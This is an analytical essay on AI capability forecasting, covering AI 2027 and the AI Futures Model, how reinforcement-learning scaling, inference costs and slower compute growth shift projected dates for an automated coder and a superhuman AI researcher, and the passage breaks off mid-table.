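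### How the scenario's pace has held up

AI 2027 has been more accurate so far than these problems might suggest. In mid-2026 its authors compared its predictions with what had happened, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held, the superhuman coder would arrive 26 to 33 months after publication instead of 23, between June 2027 and January 2028.

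This is a good record for such a specific forecast, but it provides little evidence about the part that depends on RL. AI 2027 based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mainly on straight-line extrapolations of compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, and RL was still catching up with pretraining for much of that time. The scenario's main acceleration comes in 2027, when OpenBrain has to get large gains from RL even though most of its training compute already goes to post-training.

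## How far do the AI Futures Model's dates move if progress slows?

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model has no term for RL, but its date for an automated coder (AC) depends heavily on how fast AI progressed while RL compute was catching up. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, an AC arrives in 2029 if time horizons grow superexponentially and in 2034 if they grow exponentially. During 2026 the model's authors added other ways to estimate the date, but these also rely on data from the years of rapid RL growth. The authors also moved their forecasts earlier, and by November 2026 they all expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. A slowdown would delay such a near date by less, because less progress remains to be made.

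### From compute to an automated coder

The model starts with forecasts of a leading AI developer's compute and staff. The developer runs experiments using coding labour from humans and AI agents. How much it learns from them depends on its compute for experiments and its research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. This research makes software more efficient, although new ideas get harder to find. Better software and more training compute both raise effective compute, which lets AI supply more coding labour.

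The model then uses METR's data to convert effective compute into a time horizon, and estimates when that horizon will be long enough for an AC. AI Futures Project defines an AC as an AI that, using 5% of the developer's compute, could get as much coding done by itself as the developer's human coders could without AI. Nobody knows what time horizon this requires. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years.

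A simplified formula shows what sets the pace:

months per doubling = 12 × *a* / *g*

Here *a* is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute needed to double the time horizon, and *g* is the number of OOMs effective compute grows by each year. If *a* is constant, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. In the model's median case, *a* falls with each doubling, so the horizon grows superexponentially even if *g* stays the same.

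The model also lets *g* change. Limits on chips, investment, energy and hiring may slow the growth of compute and staff, while help from AI speeds up software progress. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2031, about five years later than the AI 2027 model's. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those years. A smaller effect from AI assistance accounts for about two, and limited compute for experiments and updated parameters account for about one each.

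### Where RL growth enters the model

Forecasters can't observe *a* or *g* directly, so they choose values that reproduce recent growth in time horizons. Suppose that without any boost from RL, effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year (*g*) and the horizon doubles every seven months, so each doubling takes 0.64 OOMs (*a*). If scaling up RL shortens the doubling time to four months, a forecaster can match the data equally well by raising *g* to 1.9 or by lowering *a* to 0.37. Raising *g* means treating RL as better software, while lowering *a* implies that longer horizons take less effective compute than before. Either way, the model forecasts four-month doublings after parity, even if the horizon goes back to doubling every seven months.

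RL can also distort the estimate of how quickly *a* falls. A forecaster who fits the curve to horizons since 2024 could mistake a temporary boost from RL for the start of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo tried to avoid this in December 2025.

Lifland notes that the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes data improve in proportion to algorithms. For RL, data include the tasks an AI system practises on and the programs that check its answers. If these become harder to produce as tasks get longer, software progress could slow even if developers still have good ideas for algorithms.

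The horizon required for an AC also depends on which tasks RL has improved. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. On randomly selected tasks from inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. The horizon on easily checked tasks is therefore five or six doublings ahead of the horizon on the companies' tasks, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

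An AC has to do ordinary work, so the METR horizon it needs depends on whether these gaps persist. Redwood Research finds no sign that the gap between METR's tasks and company work is growing rapidly. If Naam is right that AI performance on real work is falling further behind extrapolations of METR's chart, a forecaster should keep raising the required horizon as models improve, because a date based on a fixed requirement will be too early.

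### Why the published dates run from 2030 to 2042

Kokotajlo tested two alternatives to his main forecast in December 2025. When he made horizon growth exponential instead of superexponential and kept his other parameters fixed, the forecast date for the AC moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030, one year later than in his main forecast.

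A simple calculation reproduces both dates. If the slower case uses a doubling time of seven months, 14 doublings take 98 months and end in February 2034. At four months each, they take 56 months and end in August 2030. The calculation leaves out help from AI, which would make the date earlier, and slower growth in compute and staff, which would make it later. The table applies the same 14 doublings to a horizon that doubles every four months until RL's boost ends and every seven months afterwards.

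| End of four-month doublings | Arrival of an AC |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | February 2034 |
| December 2026 | May 2033 |
| December 2027 | August 2032 |
| December 2028 | November 2031 |
| They continue until the AC | August 2030 |

Each additional year at the fast rate brings the AC nine months closer. Someone who expected RL to flatten at the end of 2026 should therefore have put the AC nearly three years later than someone who expected the fast rate to last. Kokotajlo doubted that he should keep his other parameters fixed in these tests. A pure exponential never reaches an infinite horizon, so it requires a different interpretation of the horizon, and perhaps a different threshold for an AC.

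One user of the model's website set the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes to 1, which makes growth exponential, and got an AC in 2042. The same change gave Kokotajlo 2034, so the eight-year difference must come from other settings or from differences between versions of the model. The user didn't list his other settings, but a longer required horizon or slower growth in effective compute could explain it. If effective compute grew half as fast throughout, the 98 months in the calculation above would become 196, and the AC would arrive in April 2042.

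The required horizon matters far more if growth is exponential than if it is superexponential. Raising it from one working month to 100 working years adds about ten doublings, or roughly six years at seven months each. On a superexponential curve, as in the AI 2027 model, the same change may hardly matter. If the first doubling takes seven months, fitting 14 doublings into the four years before Kokotajlo's original date requires each to take about 12% less time than the one before. The next ten would then take only seven months in total. Two forecasters whose thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000 can therefore give similar dates if they both assume superexponential growth, but their dates can be years apart if they both assume exponential growth.

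Lifland's forecast of December 2025 already allowed for most of these cases. With his parameters, the model put the median AC date in late 2030. He set his own median later, at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. His 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027.5 and 2085, while the model's 90th percentile was 2062. Both 2034 and 2042 lie between his median and his 90th percentile.

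Lifland didn't say how much of the delay he attributed to data, but it can't be much more than a year and a half at the median. That allows little time for a shortage of checkable tasks, though he expected synthetic data to help. Kokotajlo left his median unchanged and widened his distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AI as capable as the best experts would still not exist in 2050.

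### The revisions of April and August 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If that continued, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside help from AI, they expected progress to be slower than this, because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow. By July, new data had raised their estimate of the pace to 75%.

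AI Futures Project published its next forecasts on 2 April 2026. Kokotajlo moved his median for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. They had adopted a shorter doubling time for the time horizon, about four to four and a half months, after coding agents improved more than they expected over the previous three to five months. They also cited the rapidly growing use of these agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release.

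Three to five months is too short to show that the fast trend will last. In five months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 2.4-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows 1.6-fold. That difference is much smaller than METR's uncertainty about a single model's horizon. The growing use of coding agents is better evidence that the gains extended beyond benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether the gains would continue after RL reached parity. Kokotajlo had expected the fast rate to end, and the April revision in effect extrapolated it instead.

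The authors knew that relying on time horizons was a weakness. On 16 August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced two other measures from which the model can estimate an AC's arrival, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a developer's software engineers. A simple version of this method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially:

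months until an AC = *D* × log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*_now − 1))

Here *D* is the doubling time of the extra speed, *U*_now is current uplift and *U*_AC is the uplift that corresponds to an AC. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were a doubling time of five months, a current uplift of 2 and an AC uplift of 20. Going from 2 to 20 takes 4.2 doublings of the extra speed, or 21 months. The table changes one value at a time, and its last row multiplies the doubling time by 7/4, as in a change from four months to seven.

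| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of an AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 8.75 months | 37 | September 2029 |

The threshold for an AC is much less uncertain when measured in coding uplift than in time horizons. Raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds only four months to the forecast. Uplift also depends on how useful AI is in an engineer's actual work, including the parts that no program can check, so it wouldn't rise if RL improved only benchmark scores.

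But the estimate of how fast uplift grows still comes from the RL years. Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The forecasters adjusted this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, released near the end of that period, was above the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because colleagues thought growth was slower. If staff overstate the extra speed by a constant factor of two, correcting for this delays the AC by only one doubling, or five months. If the doubling time lengthens as RL flattens, as in the last row of the table, the AC arrives 16 months later.

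The revenue method relates a developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which was rising by 15 points a year. If RL flattened and the index went back to rising by 7 or 8 points a year, the same relationship would give tenfold growth every two years. The method therefore fully reflects a slowdown, but only if the forecaster has already assumed one. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute developers use to serve customers. Partly for this reason, the forecast uses revenue growth of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

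In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for greater confidence. He noted that AI 2027's pace of progress also pointed to an AC between mid-2027 and early 2028. This agreement helps rule out errors peculiar to one measure, such as METR's choice of tasks. But scaling up RL probably raised all these measures at once, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the growth will continue.

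The third author, Brendan Halstead, raised another possible temporary boost. A rumoured "pretraining overhang", which the model's inputs didn't account for precisely, might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. If developers were catching up on pretraining that year, that would also have made uplift and revenue grow quickly. The August post also says that treating training compute as a single quantity that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". But the new methods still extrapolate through effective compute, so they don't separate growth in RL compute from growth in pretraining.

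### The November revision

By 10 November 2026 the forecasts had changed far more. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected an SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

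The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. From this, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped progress up to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, fewer than 4% of the simulations with Kokotajlo's parameters had AI speeding progress up that much by November. Lifland and colleagues then forecast an SAR in several ways.

| Method | Forecast for an SAR |
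|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the extra research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software can improve itself ever faster without more hardware | 2027 |
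| AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The claim that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027 means that the authors estimate AI in the scenario doesn't speed up research this much until about five months later. This is compatible with their August finding that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, because that figure covers the whole period since publication and includes many other measures. AI can fall behind the scenario's schedule at first and later speed up research more than the scenario predicted.

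These methods handle the RL problem better than the earlier ones. METR's estimate uses a comparison period that Mowshowitz gives as March 2024 to October 2025, when RL compute was growing very quickly. Progress twice as fast as in that period can't just be a lingering effect of the same RL growth, though renewed growth in pretraining could still account for some of it.

The estimate also has a wide range, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration applies on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast in the central case, 1.2 times at the low end and 2.4 times at the high end. One version of the forecast assumes that the speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026. In the central case, the extra speed would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months,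 doubling about every 3.3 months, but at the low end it would hardly have grown at all. A forecast based on that growth depends on two uncertain estimates, and outsiders can't easily check the more recent one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the least weight. It comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than one in 25 simulations meet this condition. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September. If something the model leaves out caused the real acceleration, these simulations match the speed-up for the wrong reason and may not predict what comes next. Also requiring a 1.2-fold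 speed-up in May moved the dates later. The authors looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

Forecasts based on research taste may also rely too heavily on checkable tasks. In August the authors cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but on tasks whose answers researchers could verify. RL may improve performance on such tasks faster than it improves the ability to choose a research direction whose value is unclear for months. An SAR needs both skills, so extending a straight line through scores on checkable tasks could give a date that is too early.

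Mowshowitz agreed in November that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His view seems to fit the evidence better than treating 2027 as likely. METR's estimate justifies a large revision, but the authors had considered such a speed-up very unlikely three months earlier and still couldn't explain it.

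The new forecasts are much less sensitive to a slowdown than the old ones because the milestones are closer. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's main forecast put an AC four years away, so progress that was a quarter slower throughout would have delayed it by 16 months. By November 2026, the forecast date for an SAR was September 2027, only ten months away. The same slowdown would delay it by three months, and even halving the pace would move it only to July 2028. A forecaster can therefore return to a date around 2030 only by doubting that AI is speeding up research as much as METR estimates, or that the recent gains in research skill will carry over to work that is hard to check.

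## What if the gains depend on longer and costlier inference?

If AI needs very long reasoning to do a researcher's work, it may be capable of the work years before it is cheap enough to replace researchers. If a task costs 100 times the human wage when AI first does it, the cost would match the wage after two years of tenfold annual declines, or after about four years of threefold declines. The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about five- to 13-fold a year, but the cost of doing real research with AI may not fall as fast. An AI that is too expensive to replace researchers could still speed up their work.

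RL improves a model's answers at a given length of reasoning, which adds nothing to the cost of each answer, but it also teaches the model to make good use of longer reasoning, which costs more. Because a developer pays for training once but for inference at every use, when AI becomes affordable depends partly on how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

### How much of the gain came from longer thinking

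In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to separate the gain from RL itself from the gain from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed was its base model. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and extended the trend to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the two models' scores at that length is the gain from RL itself, and longer reasoning accounts for the rest of the improvement.

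| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's answers and cost about 30 times as much. Epoch AI's estimate that about half the gain came from training relied on Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking switched off, but even then its answers were about twice as long as its predecessor's. Ord's method is better for forecasting costs, although it covers only one pair of models.

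His result doesn't mean more inference could have replaced the training. Epoch AI agrees with him that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but adds that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. One of the AI Futures Model's authors gave an example from METR's tests, where GPT-4o levels off at a time horizon of about 10 minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours.

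Longer thinking also seems to explain less of the progress over several generations of models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared how fast benchmark scores improved with and without adjusting for what each model cost to run. Between April 2024 and November 2025, performance on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when they held cost constant. Rising costs explained much less of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

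The AIME finding and Ord's 92% could both be right, because Ord measured a single step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Later models reached the same scores with fewer or cheaper tokens. Longer thinking could therefore account for most of the first jump but a much smaller part of the progress over a year or two.

### When a larger bill is a problem

AI also costs more to run because it does bigger jobs. A week of work costs more than an hour when people do it too, so forecasters should compare AI's cost with the human cost of the same task. If AI completes tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, the ratio stays the same and the trend can continue. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most progress in 2025 probably fit this pattern, with the gold-medal results at the International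 Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. The argument is sound, but its charts use made-up data, so they don't show how much of the progress fits this pattern.

Gundlach and colleagues, however, provide some evidence that AI became more expensive relative to people on benchmarks. The cost of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, while the human cost of answering the questions stayed roughly constant because the questions don't get longer.

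The cost started very low, however. One of OpenAI's o3 models answered GPQA Diamond questions for about 30 cents each, far less than an expert's time would cost. If AI costs 1% as much as a person, its relative cost can rise a hundredfold before people are cheaper. At eightfold a year, that takes a little over two years. After that, using more inference to lengthen the time horizon won't bring AI closer to replacing anyone until costs fall.

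### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied to Ord that a high cost at release need not last. Developers can train smaller models to imitate a frontier model's reasoning (distillation), train models to reason more concisely, and serve them more efficiently, while chips get cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million for about the same score that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

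Epoch AI's overall estimate was a very rough five to 10 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same range for the cheapest models at each level of performance. Epoch AI's older estimates ranged from nine to 900 times a year, but they were based on the price per token and so left out the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

A larger study from September 2026, Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell even faster, at 13-fold a year. The cost of new capabilities fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the rate slows steadily between those points, a hundredfold fall takes about 16 months.

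Prices across the whole market have fallen far more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the list price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

Zhu acknowledges that the per-task result is weak evidence against Epoch AI. Zhu had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The data also covered 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their performance in Epoch AI's study.

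The studies probably disagree mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the price paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu tracks how price relates to capability across all the models on sale. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that Epoch AI accepts that real users don't keep switching and so save less. An AI developer that automates its own research can switch more easily than most users, so Epoch AI's measure fits such a developer better.

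But the developer pays the cost of compute, not the list price. Companies may charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall in price may come from shrinking profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Developers also benefit from better hardware, so their costs probably fall somewhat faster than that.

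Benchmarks may also exaggerate the savings. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, and Epoch AI considers heavily distilled models more brittle. Some models may be too small to become good general agents, no matter how developers train them. For research work, it seems reasonable to assume that costs fall by a factor of three to 10 each year, and the lower half of that range is a safer assumption for work that no program can check.

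A shortage of chips could slow the fall in prices for the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warned in 2026 that growing use of agents would push up the price of frontier capabilities, even as smaller models caught up with them. Supply has since grown quickly. In November, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed an estimate that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The rates differ because running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips.

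### From first solution to affordable substitute

If AI first does a task at *k* times the human cost, and its cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the wait until it costs the same as a person is:

lag in years = log *k* / log *f*

| Cost when AI first does the task | Falling 3 times a year | 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 13 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human cost | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.9 years |
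| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 2.7 years |

Suppose AI can first do a researcher's whole job at the end of 2027, but costs 100 times as much as the researcher. Its cost would fall to the researcher's by the end of 2029 if it drops tenfold a year, and by early 2032 if it drops threefold a year. If it drops at Zhu's rate for prices per token, this would take nine years.

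Whether a forecaster should add this lag depends on what the forecast predicts. The AI Futures Model's definition of an automated coder already limits cost, because the coder has to do its work with 5% of the developer's compute. In a discussion of the December 2025 model, a commenter imagined an automated coder that arrived in 2031 but that nobody could afford to use until 2035. One of the model's creators replied that, under the definition, the automated coder would arrive in 2035, and the 2031 system would be only a very expensive replica.

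He also thought most of the relevant gains had come from sources other than inference scaling. As one example, he noted that Claude Opus 4.5 reached high scores on SWE-bench Verified with about a fifth of the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed about two months earlier, at no more than 1.7 times the price per token. He said he would assume a slower doubling time for the time horizon if he thought inference scaling had driven much of the recent progress.

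The size of that adjustment is easy to estimate. If a share *q* of the doublings comes from spending more relative to the human cost, then:

doubling time at constant relative cost = observed doubling time / (1 − *q*)

An observed doubling time of four months becomes 5.3 months if *q* is a quarter and eight months if *q* is a half. Over 14 doublings, the number used above to reproduce Kokotajlo's dates, the time needed rises from 56 months to 75 or 112 months. Gundlach and colleagues found a share of a half for GPQA Diamond. Their results for SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to the work of an automated coder, suggest a smaller share. The adjustment also overstates the delay while AI is cheaper than people, because spending can still rise. A forecaster should either slow the doubling time or add a lag at the end, because doing both counts the same cost twice.

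### What a developer could do with an expensive researcher

A developer's budget for AI labour can grow while the cost of that labour falls. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year. If a company that size spent 5% of its budget on AI researchers, it would spend $2 billion a year. If a human researcher costs $1 million a year and an AI doing the same work costs 100 times as much, that would buy the equivalent of 20 researchers. The table shows how that number grows.

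| Time since AI could first do the job | Cost falls 3 times a year, fixed budget | Cost falls 3 times a year, budget grows 4 times | Cost falls 10 times a year, fixed budget | Cost falls 10 times a year, budget grows 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 year | 60 | 240 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 years | 180 | 2,880 | 2,000 | 32,000 |

With a growing budget, the company can match a staff of 2,000 in less than two years even if costs fall only threefold a year, compared with more than four years on a fixed budget. This comparison suits the definition of an automated coder better than one based on wages, because the definition refers to a share of compute. It also makes the date depend on whether spending keeps growing at this rate.

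Until the AI workforce is large, further gains in capability may add little to research output. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks divided between *L* human researchers and enough compute to do the work of *X* researchers. Once AI can do a share of the tasks equal to *X* / (*L* + *X*), being able to do more tasks doesn't increase output, because the compute is already fully used and people have to do some of the tasks AI could do. With 2,000 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of 20, that share is about 1%. With enough compute to do the work of 2,000, it is 50%. When Tadepalli fitted the model to data on recent progress, efficiency was a tighter constraint than capability in 80% of the simulations.

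This model treats a unit of AI labour as equally productive on every task that AI can do, but some results are worth far more than the labour that went into them. If a company spends $40 billion a year on compute, a method that cut its compute needs by 1% would save it $400 million a year. The company would pay $5 million in inference costs to find that method, even if a human team could do the same work for $50,000 but would take a year longer. An AI that is far too expensive to replace the staff could therefore speed up research, including research into cheaper inference. However, choosing in advance which problems are worth the money takes a kind of judgement that is still hard for AI.

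Expensive answers can also become training data. If a developer pays $50,000 each for 10,000 solutions to difficult problems, it spends $500 million, or 1.25% of a $40 billion budget. It can then train a cheaper model to reach similar answers with less reasoning, much as the fictional OpenBrain does in AI 2027. The developer pays for the expensive inference only once, as a training cost. This works best when a program can check the solutions, because otherwise the cheaper model also learns from the mistakes. The lag should therefore be shortest for coding and mathematics, and longest for work such as choosing a research direction.

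## How long is the delay if total compute growth slows too?

Growth in total compute will probably slow around 2028 or 2029. Milestones due before then are unaffected, but those due a year or two later could slip by a few months to several years. After parity, growth in RL compute slows along with growth in the total. If total training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes 30 months instead of 20.

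At Ord's exchange rate, parity halves training compute's contribution, to 0.8 pretraining-equivalent OOMs a year. If growth in total compute also slows to 2.5-fold, the contribution falls further, to about 0.5.

### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the effect of slower compute growth from two equations:

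Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is software efficiency. F can be any smooth function. E is the compute a developer uses for experiments, though earlier sections used E for effective compute. The exponent λ sets the returns to experiments and, as in Kwa's model, β sets how quickly improvements get harder.

The first equation implies that the horizon's growth rate is γ times the combined growth rates of C and A, where γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. In the second, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, that ratio settles down once A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which gives:

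growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research and development (R&D) compute, so both grow at the same rate *g*:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that requires γ to have been constant, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

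Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and λ/β at about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 OOMs, software efficiency grows by 0.57 OOMs and effective compute by 1.17 OOMs. The horizon grows by 0.53 OOMs a year, so it doubles about every seven months, as it did historically. If compute growth halves to 0.3 OOMs a year, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked that γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Models in a family share the same algorithms but differ in compute. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope fitted all 30 data points well (R² = 0.906).

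The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which left the larger models with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

This suggests that more training compute lengthens the horizon at a steady rate when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't test the other half of the argument, that compute for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. The historical trends can't settle that either, because developers' staff grew exponentially over the same years. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including them makes little difference.

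### Why distant milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. The 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the old trend implies.

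The delay depends on how much of the journey is left when growth slows. If a milestone is *m* months away at that point and growth falls to a fraction *r* of its old rate, then:

delay = *m* × (1/*r* − 1)

Suppose growth falls to a quarter of its old rate in January 2028. If the 50% horizon was due to reach one month in March 2029, the remaining progress takes 56 months instead of 14, a delay of 42 months, or three and a half years. If the 80% horizon is two doublings behind, it was due 14 months after the 50% horizon, and its delay is 84 months, or seven years. The 80% milestone is delayed longer because more of its doublings fall in the slow period. Both delays are close to the published ones.

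AI has since moved well ahead of the trend behind the published delay. From 16 hours in May 2026, the 50% horizon reaches one month in July 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in May 2028 if it doubles every seven. The same slowdown wouldn't delay the first date but would move the second to May 2029. The published delay for this milestone is therefore out of date, but the reasoning still applies to longer horizons.

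### Where the model could go wrong

The most consequential assumption is that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, because adding AI researchers wouldn't speed up progress. In the version with human researchers, labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to offset a halving of compute growth. Hiring people can't achieve that, but AI agents might. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, so the proportional relationship between compute growth and algorithmic progress may already no longer hold there.

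A one-off boost from RL would bias the forecast in the other direction. Over the seven years from 2018 to 2025, compute that grows fourfold a year rises by 4.2 OOMs, and a horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 12 times, or 2.9 times per OOM. If two of those 12 doublings came from RL catching up with pretraining, later compute growth would bring only 2.4 doublings per OOM. The horizon would then double every 8.4 months at the old rate of compute growth. At half that rate, it would double every 17 months instead of every 14.

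This error is fairly small because the data cover a long period. A forecaster who fitted the same model only to the years since 2024, with four-month doublings, would get five doublings per OOM and expect the horizon to double every eight months after compute growth halved, twice as fast as the lasting figure implies. But if developers keep finding new methods that start as small as RL did, those two doublings could recur without much growth in total compute. Halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by 42% instead of 50%.

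The test on Llama and Qwen can't show how RL changes the slope, because those models got nearly all their compute from pretraining. With γ at 0.454, ten times more pretraining lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. At Ord's exchange rate, ten times more RL lengthens it 1.4-fold, and ten times more of both lengthens it fourfold. How long a slowdown delays AI therefore depends partly on which stage of training developers cut back.

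Returns to compute may also fall as models grow, as the flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models weakly suggests. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The longer estimate rests on evidence from only two model families, but it shows how much more a compute slowdown would delay progress if returns flattened at the same time.

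### Longer waits for more compute

In 2025 Epoch AI gave a reason to expect compute growth to slow even if investors stay enthusiastic. Nobody will pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors fund one step, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects require slower kinds of construction.

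| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
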